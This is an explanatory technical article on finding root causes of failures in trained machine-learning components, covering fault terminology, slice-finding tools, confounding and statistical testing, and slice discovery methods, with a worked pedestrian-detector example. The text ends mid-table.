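# Finding the root causes of failures in machine-learning components

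## What is a fault in a component that was trained rather than programmed?

A machine-learning component is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The pedestrian detector in a car and the language model behind a chat service are both machine-learning components. All such components sometimes give wrong outputs. To address this, engineers have to find out which inputs trigger the wrong outputs, what the component computes when they occur, where the defect came from and how much harm it does. This work is usually called root-cause analysis, or fault localisation when the aim is to identify the defective part. The evidence consists of the component's inputs, the intermediate values it computes and its measured performance.

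### From input to output

Most of the components in question are neural networks. A network receives its input as a list of numbers; for an image, these are the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many units that all do the same small calculation. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function replaces negative sums with zero:

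a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and the result a is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the input of the next. The last layer produces the output, such as a confidence of 0.83 that part of the picture contains a pedestrian.

Training sets the weights. They start out as random numbers. The training program feeds in an example for which people have supplied the right answer (its label), and a loss function measures how far the network's output lies from that answer. The program then computes, for every weight, how the loss L would change if the weight grew slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

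w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Engineers choose the step size η, called the learning rate, along with other hyperparameters such as the number of layers and the loss function. After many steps, the outputs match most of the labels, though no one has written down what any given unit should respond to.

### Failure, fault and root cause

A failure is an output that is wrong according to the component's specification or the example's label. A fault is a defect whose correction would remove a class of failures. The root cause is the earliest correctable condition in the chain that leads to a failure.

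Engineering standards use "fault", "error" and "failure" in slightly different ways. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a software vocabulary in which a human error appears in the program as a fault, which can produce a failure. In ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, the fault comes before the error. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes a fault as an abnormal condition that can lead to an error (a gap between a computed value and the correct one), which can in turn cause a failure. In both vocabularies, the failure comes last and is distinct from the fault that has to be fixed.

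The term "root cause" has a practical meaning. A US Department of Energy standard for investigating events at the department's nuclear plants, DOE (1993), defines root causes as the fundamental causes whose correction prevents recurrence, and adds that people can typically correct them without further research. The department dropped sample remedies from its current standard, *Causal Analysis* (2024), reasoning that an analyst who struggles to think of a remedy has probably not found an actionable cause.

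The root cause therefore depends on what the investigator can change, so different teams can correctly name different root causes for the same failure. Suppose a detector misses children because its training set contains few of them, and the set contains few because the requirements did not mention children. A team that has only the finished weights will trace the failure to the weights. A team that commissions the data can trace it to the training set, and a team that writes the requirements can trace it to the requirements.

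### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineering developed around parts that wear out, and it distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. In Ansys's definitions, a random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during a part's lifetime but follows a probability distribution, so engineers can predict its rate with reasonable accuracy. They state the rate in failures per billion hours. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacture or maintenance, and changing the design or the process eliminates it. A second copy of a part protects well against random failure, since two copies seldom break at the same moment. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains that a second copy is useless against a systematic failure because both copies have the same faulty behaviour.

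A trained network's wrong outputs are systematic failures. Once training has fixed the weights, the same image produces the same miss on every run (though language models often add deliberate randomness when they pick words), and a copy of the network misses the same pedestrian. A miss rate of 3 per cent therefore measures how often troublesome inputs turn up, unlike the failure rate of a resistor. It will rise when the car moves to a foggier city, even though the detector has not changed.

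In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) describes failure as a causal chain. Limits in the training data or the architecture leave the model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, which he calls triggering conditions, expose this insufficiency and lead to a wrong output. If no later processing step compensates for the error, the system acts unsafely. Nobody knows exactly how often each triggering condition occurs on real roads, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

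Khlaaf concludes that methods from hardware safety do not suit machine learning. She mainly criticizes failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a device could break and what would follow. Burton wants to keep a similar method but have it examine the model's insufficiencies instead of broken parts. Burton's version drops the assumption that Khlaaf objects to most, that breakage is random, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

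### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

When an ordinary program gives a wrong result, a programmer can step through the code to find the statement that caused it. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) attributes the difference to control flow. Developers write the branches of an ordinary program, whereas in deep-learning software (software built on networks of many layers) a trained model determines the output. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and the same lines run whether a detector finds a pedestrian or misses one, so no line encodes the wrong decision.

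That leaves the weights, and each weight affects many decisions. A programmer can often repair a branch that runs only in the faulty case, but an engineer who adjusts a weight until the network detects a pedestrian it had missed also changes the calculation for many other images, including some that the network had right.

The natural next step is to change whatever looks suspicious and train again, but chance also affects the result. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) note that retraining with exactly the same settings can produce a slightly different model with slightly different performance. A small gain after a change of learning rate may therefore be due to chance. To compare candidate repairs, the researchers train each version ten times and average the accuracy, which is practical for small networks but seldom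 for very large ones.

Even when a repair reliably improves performance, the fault remains somewhat uncertain, because several different repairs may remove the same failure. Humbatova and colleagues search through variants of a faulty training program and keep those that perform at least as well as the version with the known repair. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) reports that some alternatives do better than the known repair, which also makes it harder to score fault-localisation tools in benchmarks. A successful repair proves that the change was sufficient, but not that the thing changed was the only defect or the most sensible one to correct.

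### Where a root cause can lie

The table lists the places to look, with made-up examples for a pedestrian detector.

| Place | Example | What the diagnosis lets an engineer do |
|---|---|---|
| Input conditions | Misses pile up when low sun dazzles the camera | Collect more such images, add another kind of sensor, or keep the car out of those conditions |
| Learned representation | Inner layers compute nearly the same activations for a dark coat and a hedge | Adjust the weights, change the architecture, or watch for the pattern during operation |
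| Training data | Few children, or many wrong labels | Add, relabel or remove examples, then retrain |
| Training program | A learning rate so high that the weights never settle | Correct the setting or the code and retrain on the same data |
| Requirements or assumed operating conditions | No document states at what distance the detector must find a child | Rewrite the requirement, or restrict where the system may operate |
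| Surrounding system | Another program swaps the colours before the image arrives | Repair that program and leave the network alone |

Low sun, in the first row, is a trigger in Burton's sense rather than a defect, and it counts as a root cause only for someone who can do something about the sun in the camera. Many researchers use "root cause" more loosely. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (DNN stands for deep neural network), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) look for root causes in the characteristics of the failing images. One of their examples is a network that classifies who or what occupies a car seat. If a group of its failures shows child seats with a bag in them, engineers can retrain the network on more images of child seats with objects in them, or add radar if retraining does not work.

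Such a description also helps them judge the harm. Objects in child seats may be common, but they lead to false alarms. A network that misreads a driver's gaze may fail to register that the driver is not watching the road. The description still only covers which images the network fails on. When two properties tend to occur together, both can be associated with failure even though only one contributes to it, which statisticians call confounding.

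Perception components often lack the requirements that ordinary software usually has. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and argues that a training set is not an adequate substitute because it covers only the cases in it, while a specification covers a possibly infinite set. Burton shows how much a phrase like "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves out. Somebody has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

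Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, work through a case in a driving simulator. Their system joins a trained pedestrian detector to a braking controller with fixed rules. They start from a relation that is standard in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions D about the surroundings hold, a system that behaves according to its specification S satisfies the requirements R. A failure is evidence that D is incomplete, R is vague or unrealistic, or S does not do what R demands. In test runs, the detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, even in good weather. In 50 per cent fog, it missed the children again and sometimes detected adults late.

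Bennaceur and colleagues trace similar-looking misses to different causes. The system plainly has to detect a child on a clear day, so the assumptions hold and the detector is at fault if it misses one. Fog breaks the assumption that pedestrians are visible. A miss in fog counts against the detector only if the system ought to handle that much fog, and nobody had stated how much fog it ought to handle. The paper treats a miss in 50 per cent fog as a genuine failure because that much fog is plausible on real roads. It treats a miss in extreme fog as a sign that the operating conditions need a limit.

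The repairs show how loosely a remedy can fit a diagnosis:

- A larger detector was more accurate but slower (7.22 milliseconds per image against 5.62), and the car still braked too late at short distances.
- Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut collisions in the previously failing scenarios from 100 per cent to none in normal weather. With only 50 examples the gain was negligible.
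- Gentle braking from 30 per cent confidence upwards, with no retraining at all, cut collisions with children from 100 per cent to 8 per cent, or 2 runs in 25.
- At the level of requirements, the team wrote down limits for visibility, thresholds for delay and confidence, and weaker braking guarantees for uncertain cases.

Blaming either the training data or the braking rule is defensible, and the choice falls to whoever can change one or the other. The numbers come from a few dozen simulator runs. The fog result is the least reliable because the paper reports that braking in fog went from never succeeding to always succeeding after the extra training, but elsewhere mentions remaining failures in bad weather after that same step.

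Faults in the surrounding system can look like faults in the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a month in which users of Claude, the company's language model, complained of worse answers because of three bugs in the infrastructure. The first sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. The second put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

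Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, and together they looked like random decline. Retraining would have fixed none of them. An earlier workaround had also masked the compiler bug. The engineers removed it because they had corrected a problem with numerical precision that they believed was the root cause, but a deeper problem remained.

### An invented test set

The following example uses an invented test set because real cases seldom have numbers simple enough to follow through several methods. A team runs a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian, and the detector misses 420 of the pedestrians. The team has recorded whether each image shows day or night and whether the pedestrian appears small or large in the image.

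| Time of day | Pedestrian in the image | Images | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Small | 1,600 | 176 |
| Night | Large | 400 | 4 |
| Day | Small | 1,600 | 176 |
| Day | Large | 6,400 | 64 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 420 |

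## Which recorded input conditions go with failure?

The team behind the invented test set can use its records to compare miss rates between groups of images, which researchers call slices. A slice is a subset of the inputs that share a property someone can describe in words. The miss rate is 9 per cent for night images (180 of 2,000) and 3 per cent for day images (240 of 8,000). It is 11 per cent for small pedestrians and 1 per cent for large ones.

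With two attributes, a person can check every slice by hand. Real test inputs may also record the weather, the distance and the camera model, or in medicine the patient's age and the type of scanner. Twenty yes/no attributes allow about 3.5 billion slices, because a description can require yes, require no or leave out each attribute, so programs do the searching. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called Slice Finder. In *SliceLine*, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) aimed for a faster search that is certain to find the highest-scoring slices. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduced DivExplorer, which lists every slice above a chosen size.

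All three programs start from a table with one row per test input, one column for each recorded attribute and one for the model's error. They group numeric values, such as age, into ranges. A candidate slice is a single condition ("night") or several joined by "and" ("night and small").

### Scoring a slice

The failure rate alone is a poor guide, because the worst rates usually belong to tiny slices that had bad luck. Slice Finder compares a slice S with its counterpart S′, meaning all the remaining inputs, and computes an effect size:

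φ = √2 · [ψ(S) − ψ(S′)] / √(σ²(S) + σ²(S′))

Here ψ is the average loss in a group and σ² is the variance of the individual losses. A φ of 1 means the two groups' average losses differ by one standard deviation. The user chooses a minimum φ, and a slice must also pass Welch's t-test, which checks whether the gap is larger than sampling noise would produce. Slice Finder ranks slices by shortest description, then by largest size.

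SliceLine combines error and size in one number:

score = α · (ē(S)/ē − 1) − (1 − α) · (n/|S| − 1)

The first bracket measures how far the slice's average error ē(S) exceeds the overall average ē. The second is a penalty that grows as the slice's size |S| shrinks relative to the n rows of the whole table. The user sets the weight α. Sagadeeva and Boehm give 0.5 as the algorithm's default but use 0.95 in most of their experiments. At α = 0.5, the size penalty always equals or exceeds the error term, so no slice can score above zero. SliceLine then reports no slices, because it reports only those with positive scores.

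DivExplorer has the simplest score, called divergence, which is the rate of a given kind of error in a slice minus the overall rate. Pastor and colleagues apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending within two years. COMPAS wrongly rated 8.8 per cent of people who did not reoffend as high-risk. Among those who were African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three earlier offences, the rate was 30.8 per cent, a divergence of 22 percentage points.

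On the invented test set, counting a miss as a loss of 1 and a detection as 0, the formulas give these values:

| Slice | Images | Miss rate | Effect size (Slice Finder) | Score at α = 0.95 (SliceLine) | Divergence (DivExplorer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,200 | 11% | 0.43 | 1.43 | +6.8 points |
| Small and night | 1,600 | 11% | 0.32 | 1.28 | +6.8 points |
| Night | 2,000 | 9% | 0.25 | 0.89 | +4.8 points |

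### Cutting the search short

Slice Finder begins with single conditions. If a slice has a large enough effect and passes the significance test, the program lists it and does not refine it. It adds another condition to the slices that fell short, tests again, and stops once it has as many slices as the user asked for. It favors large slices with short descriptions because engineers can act on them more easily, but the search may stop at only part of the real condition.

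SliceLine can rule out whole groups of slices without evaluating them. A slice with three conditions lies inside each of the two-condition slices it is built from, so it cannot contain more rows or more total error than any of them. SliceLine uses those limits to calculate the highest score the narrower slice could reach. If that score is too low for the current list of top slices, SliceLine drops the slice and every narrower slice inside it. It also ignores slices with fewer than 32 rows or 1 per cent of the data, whichever is larger.

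DivExplorer examines every slice above a minimum size, whatever its divergence, because adding conditions can raise or lower divergence and a slice that looks harmless may contain a bad one. The resulting list is long and repetitive. On US census data, where a model predicts who earns more than $50,000, DivExplorer found 4,534 slices. Pastor and colleagues then removed any slice if dropping one of its conditions changed the divergence by 5 points or less, which left 40.

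### What the evaluations found

Chung and colleagues ran Slice Finder on the same kind of census data. The largest slice it found was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 people and had an effect size of 0.58. The next two slices were husbands and wives. Together they contain nearly the same number of people as the married slice, so three of the top five slices probably describe one group.

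Nobody knows which slices of the census data are faulty, so the researchers also planted faults by randomly flipping labels in half the cases in chosen slices. Slice Finder's step-by-step search recovered the planted slices more accurately than either a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping slices, or a method that grouped similar rows. This is a favourable test because every planted fault exactly matches a combination of recorded attributes.

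Pastor and colleagues planted errors in artificial data to show that a search that stops early can miss the full condition for failure. The data have ten yes/no attributes, and the errors occur only where the same three attributes are all yes or all no. DivExplorer ranked these two three-way combinations highest. With its default settings, Slice Finder returned the six pairs contained in them and stopped, because each pair already met its effect-size threshold. It found the full combinations after the researchers raised the threshold to 1.65.

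In a user study of DivExplorer, 35 computer science students also tried to identify a bias that the researchers had planted among defendants over 45 with a misdemeanour charge. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's output, 88.89 per cent named the group fully or in part, against 20 per cent of those who saw only examples of right and wrong classifications. Most of the Slice Finder group named only half of the condition. The groups were tiny, though, as 88.89 per cent would be eight students out of nine. Reviewers for ACM SIGMOD, the database group of a computing society, later reproduced all of the paper's tables and figures, which supports the computations but does not address the small sample.

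Sagadeeva and Boehm measured SliceLine's speed and pruning but did not check whether the slices it finds correspond to real faults. On a dataset of 192 million rows, SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of machines. It was this fast partly because only 209 of about 75.6 million single conditions covered enough rows to qualify.

### Night or size?

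In the invented test set, night images fail three times as often as day images, but the difference disappears when pedestrian size is held constant. Small pedestrians appear in 80 per cent of the night images and 20 per cent of the day images. They fail at 11 per cent both by night and by day, and large ones fail at 1 per cent in both. A significance test on night against day would not reveal this. Chance cannot explain the overall gap, since Welch's test gives a t of about 9, where 2 would normally be enough. An engineer who saw only that result might order more night images.

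Apparent size is a confounder: it is correlated with both the time of day and the failure rate, which makes night look harmful. Stratification corrects for this by comparing night with day within each size group. A weighted average expresses the same correction as a single number. If the night images had the day's mix of sizes, their miss rate would be 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%, the same as the day rate.

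Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse this problem for models that predict, for example, health outcomes in different ethnic groups. They show that even the best possible model generally has different average performance across groups, because the groups differ in their mix of easy and hard cases. If the link between a person's characteristics and the outcome is the same in every group, the gap disappears when the evaluation reweights the data to compare people with the same characteristics. If the link differs, a gap can remain after reweighting, and that gap deserves more attention than the raw one. They also caution that the way the data were selected can distort both comparisons. For example, if a team had kept night images mainly when the detector struggled with them, neither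 the raw nor the adjusted comparison could be trusted without knowing how the team chose the images.

The scores of the three search programs include no such adjustment, so an engineer has to run the stratified comparison separately. At a threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder would report small pedestrians but not night, while at 0.2 it would report both. DivExplorer's clean-up removes "small and night", since night adds nothing to small. With a threshold of 5 points it also removes "night", which has a divergence of 4.8 points, but with a threshold of 4 it would keep it. DivExplorer also divides a slice's divergence among its conditions by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each condition adds over every order of adding them. For "small and night", night adds 4.8 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes after small. It therefore receives 2.4 of the 6.8 points,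 about a third, even though size accounts for the entire gap.

Some recent methods control for some confounders. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which concerns medical images, compares error rates with and without an attribute among cases that have the same true label. This prevents a difference in how common a disease is from being mistaken for a difference in how well the model recognises it. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a gap between two populations can be interpreted causally within a subgroup where they don't differ in the features that influence both population membership and outcome.

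In the pedestrian data, the size groups meet that standard only if nothing else affects the miss rate. Small pedestrians may be hard to detect because they are far away, blurred or partly hidden, rather than because they are small. Stratification also quickly leaves little data in each group. Only 400 night images show a large pedestrian, and the 4 misses among them are compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.4 to 2.5 per cent.

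### False alarms

The more slices a program tests, the more of them look bad by chance. Suppose a model's failures are unrelated to any of twenty yes/no attributes. These attributes give 40 single conditions (20 × 2) and 760 pairs (190 pairs of attributes, each with four combinations of values), or 800 slices in total. If an engineer tests each slice for a raised failure rate and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false positive per test, the tests will wrongly flag about 40 slices, enough to fill a list of the ten worst.

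The bluntest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/800, or about 0.00006, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent. Milder corrections instead limit the share of false alarms among the reported slices. Slice Finder uses one called α-investing, in which each test uses up some of the accepted risk and each discovery restores some. The search can therefore continue without a number of tests fixed in advance. Slice Finder uses much of the risk on the early tests because the large slices come first. However, Chung and colleagues left significance testing out of most of their experiments. Their top five slices on credit-card fraud include four with only 27 to 29 transactions each, and none of these was tested for significance.

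Another remedy is to search one part of the data and confirm the findings on another. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) do this for tables of personal or medical data, splitting each dataset into four equal parts for training, search, significance testing and final evaluation. They measure performance by the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. To test a slice, they draw 1,000 random subsets of the confirmation data with the same size and the same balance of positive and negative cases, and count the subsets on which the model performs at least as badly. They then correct for the number of slices they test. Their search can also compare each slice with the broader ones that contain it, so that an extra condition counts only if the model performs worse when it is added.

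Both remedies make it harder to find small slices that really are bad. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 pedestrian images show people with umbrellas, and that the detector's true miss rate on them is 11 per cent, compared with a normal rate of 4.2 per cent. An uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level needs at least 9 misses to flag the slice, which happens 78 per cent of the time. With Bonferroni's correction for 800 tests, it needs at least 15, which happens only 13 per cent of the time.

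Confirmation on separate data does somewhat better in this example. If the engineer searches half the images and tests a shortlist of ten slices on the other half, the umbrella slice has about 50 images there and needs 7 misses to be confirmed. If it makes the shortlist, it reaches 7 misses 31 per cent of the time.

Sagadeeva and Boehm use a minimum slice size instead of a significance test. They argue that the minimum, the short list of results and human inspection make false discoveries unlikely. This underrates the problem, because a search that ranks thousands of slices by error favours those whose error is high by chance. Their score also penalises small slices. At α = 0.95, the umbrella slice would need a failure rate above 26 per cent to score above zero.

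In the current software library, SliceLine's *Slicefinder* requires a slice to have at least 10 rows by default. Under the paper's formula, the default weight of 0.6 admits only slices that contain more than two thirds of all the errors, so this low minimum is mostly harmless unless a user raises the weight. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a minimum size with significance tests and explores the slices with the strongest statistical evidence first.

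### What 30 images can prove

Suppose a slice has 30 images and 3 misses. Its failure rate of 10 per cent is more than double the overall rate of 4.2 per cent. To estimate how uncertain the slice's rate is, DivExplorer first assumes that every true failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. After k misses in n images, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For 3 misses in 30, 95 per cent of that distribution lies between 3.6 and 26 per cent, so the slice's true failure rate could be close to the overall rate or about six times as high.

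If the detector missed every kind of pedestrian 4.2 per cent of the time, about 13 in 100 random sets of 30 images would contain at least 3 misses by chance. Finding no misses in 30 images also doesn't rule out a problem with a slice, because a slice with a true failure rate of 9 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of showing none.

If the condition matters, it makes sense to collect more images of it. With 30 misses in 300 images, the interval narrows to roughly 7 to 14 per cent, which excludes the overall rate. The new images also provide a held-out test of the finding, because they weren't used in the search that identified the slice.

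### Attributes that nobody recorded

These methods can find only conditions that appear in the table. If the team had not recorded apparent size, all three programs would have scored night as the worst condition, and more data would only have made that misleading result look more certain. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which compares language models, notes more generally that searching by metadata works only if someone has specified the relevant categories and the data includes them.

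People tend to record the input conditions that are easiest to record. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluation results, and found 17 kinds of slicing criteria. Nearly all came from existing labels, such as subject area (used 65 times), or from simple calculations, such as text length (61 times). Only one, the topic of the text, required machine learning.

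The conditions that developers suspect are often hard to express as a simple program. Yang and colleagues judge that 32 of the 41 tests in an earlier set for language software have this problem. One example is a test of whether a model gives a writer's own opinion more weight than opinions the writer reports. Even when a condition is simple, a keyword search can miss relevant inputs. For example, a developer checking whether a filter for abusive comments wrongly flags remarks about Muslims can search for "muslim" or "islam", but will miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Yang and colleagues have a language model read each comment and fill in the missing attribute, which works once somebody suspects the right condition. Finding a condition that nobody has thought of requires methods that work from the inputs themselves.

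## How are failure conditions found when nobody has recorded them?

Slice discovery is the search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly when nobody has recorded what the inputs in each group have in common. The pedestrian team would need it if they had kept only their 10,000 images and the detector's outputs. Apparent size would not be recorded, and an engineer could not act on a condition such as "pixel 4,012 is dark and pixel 977 is bright". Most methods look for similar failures and leave a person or a second model to describe the similarity.

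### The slice discovery problem

The standard formal statement comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. Each input X has a label Y and may belong to several hidden slices. Membership of slice u is a variable Sᵤ that equals 1 for members and 0 for everything else. A model h underperforms on the slice if its average performance there is worse than elsewhere by more than a chosen margin ε:

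E[m(h(X), Y) | Sᵤ = 1] < E[m(h(X), Y) | Sᵤ = 0] − ε

Here m is a measure such as accuracy, for which higher is better. A slice discovery method receives the trained model and a set of labelled examples, but not the memberships. It returns several slicing functions ψ, each of which marks every example as inside or outside a group. The method succeeds if, for every hidden slice u, at least one function ψᵥ picks out mostly members of that slice:

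P(Sᵤ = 1 | ψᵥ(X, Y) = 1) > β

The user chooses the threshold β. The examples should be ones the model did not see in training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few errors on it reveal little about how they handle new inputs.

This success condition measures only precision, the share of the returned group that belongs to the slice. A function that picked 10 of the 3,200 small pedestrians would satisfy it, even if the detector had missed all ten. That is harmless in a benchmark, where the researchers already know that the model underperforms on the hidden slice. In practice nobody knows this, and ten misses that look alike are weak evidence of how the detector performs on the other 3,190 images.

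### Grouping failures that look alike

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual procedure into four steps. A program converts each input into an embedding, often reduces it to fewer numbers, groups the inputs, and ranks the groups by the model's performance. Some methods also describe each group in words.

The embedding determines which resemblances the program can find. If it leaves out umbrellas, no clustering method can separate the pedestrians who carry them. Many methods use the activations in the examined network's last layer before the output. Others use a separate model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and a fitting text similar embeddings. In tests on classifiers with known weaknesses in photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues recovered the weak slices better with CLIP than with the classifier's own activations,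 by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading correlation. A network that uses the sky to recognise birds has to represent the sky somewhere, so its own activations contain the relevant information. (Other methods cluster failures by the network's relevance scores or concepts, or by the training examples that influenced them.)

Clustering by embedding alone would group images by appearance, whether or not the detector fails on them. Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, therefore takes errors into account through a mixture model. The model treats the data as if they came from a fixed number of groups. Each group j has a share of the examples, a normal distribution of embeddings with its own mean and spread, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. Within a group, the embedding, label and prediction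 are assumed to be independent. The program looks for the groups that maximise this log-likelihood:

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Example i has embedding zᵢ, label yᵢ and model prediction ŷᵢ. The program alternates between calculating the probability that each example belongs to each group and using those probabilities to update the groups' means, spreads and proportions. The user sets γ. When γ is zero, the grouping depends only on appearance, and higher values produce groups that are more uniform in their type of error.

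Suppose the pedestrian detector has miss rates of 1 and 11 per cent on two groups of equal size, and the embedding of one image fits both groups equally well. All the images contain a pedestrian, so the label makes no difference. With γ = 1, if the detector missed this pedestrian, the image belongs to the second group with probability 0.11/(0.11 + 0.01), or 92 per cent. If the detector found the pedestrian, the probability is 0.89/(0.89 + 0.99), or 47 per cent. Two nearly identical images can therefore end up in different groups because the detector failed on only one of them.

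Domino took this idea from Spotlight, a method from 2021. Spotlight uses the network's own activations without compressing them, and solves an optimisation problem to find a region where the loss is high instead of dividing all the data into clusters. PlaneSpot, from 2023, compresses the activations to two numbers per image, whereas Domino compresses CLIP embeddings to 128. PlaneSpot then fits a mixture of normal distributions to those two numbers and the model's predicted probabilities.

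Small groups can rank worst through bad luck, as slices in a table can. Olesen and colleagues score each group by the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the true answer, coded as 0 or 1. They resample each group many times to estimate the uncertainty of its score. They choose as worst the group whose score is still poor at the favourable end of its range, so a group is less likely to rank worst because of a few unlucky images.

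To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It compares the result with the text embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match. For a group of missed pedestrians, the subtraction would remove most of what all pedestrians share, and the closest match might be "umbrella" or "night".

### Tests against known slices

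Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They used recorded attributes to define slices, then hid those attributes from the methods. To create weaknesses, they made a subclass rare in the training data, correlated the label with another property, or gave a subclass many wrong labels. They kept a trained model only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice than elsewhere. They also simulated models with random errors outside the chosen slice, because a real model may have other weaknesses, and a method that found one of those would be marked wrong.

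Domino identified 36 per cent of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the type of weakness. A much simpler method, which just separated true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, beat Domino's mixture model on slices caused by correlations. This makes sense because if a network treats sky as evidence of a bird, most of its false positives will be pictures of sky without birds, so sorting by type of error isolates the slice.

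Yu and colleagues argue that clustering pursues coherence only indirectly, and they propose a way to measure it. They link every example to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding, with qᵢⱼ = 1 if example j is one of the neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is the average number of these links per member that stay inside the slice:

MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j in S

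Four images that are all neighbours of one another have 12 links and a compactness of 3, while four images in two separate pairs have 4 links and a compactness of 1. The measure uses neighbours instead of overall distance because a group can stretch along a curved path in the embedding. Photographs of a street from noon to midnight might form such a path, with small steps between consecutive images but a large distance between the ends.

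Their algorithm, MCSD, searches for a slice with high loss and high compactness by giving each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1:

maximise Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ · Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, with Σ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here lᵢ is the model's loss on example i, λ is the weight given to compactness, and α is the largest share of the n examples that the slice may contain. Suppose λ is 0.1. A missed pedestrian with a loss of 1 and no neighbours in the slice adds 1 to the total. A detected pedestrian with almost no loss but six mutual neighbours in the slice adds about 1.2, because each mutual pair counts as two links. The slice can therefore include successes that resemble the failures. Since MCSD needs only a loss for each example, it also works for tasks other than classification.

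Yu and colleagues compared the methods on the benchmark that Eyuboglu's group created. The scores give the percentage of the ten highest-ranked examples in a returned slice that belonged to the true slice.

| Method | Embedding in its original design | How it forms a slice | Correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Network's own activations | Searches for high loss | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
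| PlaneSpot | The same, compressed to two numbers | Mixture model | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | CLIP, compressed to 128 numbers | Mixture model with labels and predictions | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | CLIP | Maximises loss and compactness | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD also has the most compact slices, but this is expected because the algorithm maximises compactness. Its precision is better evidence, because the true slices were defined independently. More compact slices are also not always more precise. On the correlation cases, Spotlight's slices were more compact than Domino's (4.78 against 4.14) but less precise.

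### Do people draw the right conclusions from slices?

A benchmark can check a slice against a known answer, but an engineer has to look at a set of images and work out what is wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and did not plant any faults. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the network's errors, giving 60 slices in total.

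The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine-learning experience. Each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, so the study collected 180 hypotheses. Three people saw each slice, which appeared as 20 images with the failures marked. Participants described a group they thought the network did badly on, selected the images that matched, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

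To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked images of the same object by their CLIP similarity to the description and went through the closest ones by hand, keeping up to 40 that matched. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and excluded the other 44 from the results on correctness.

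| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
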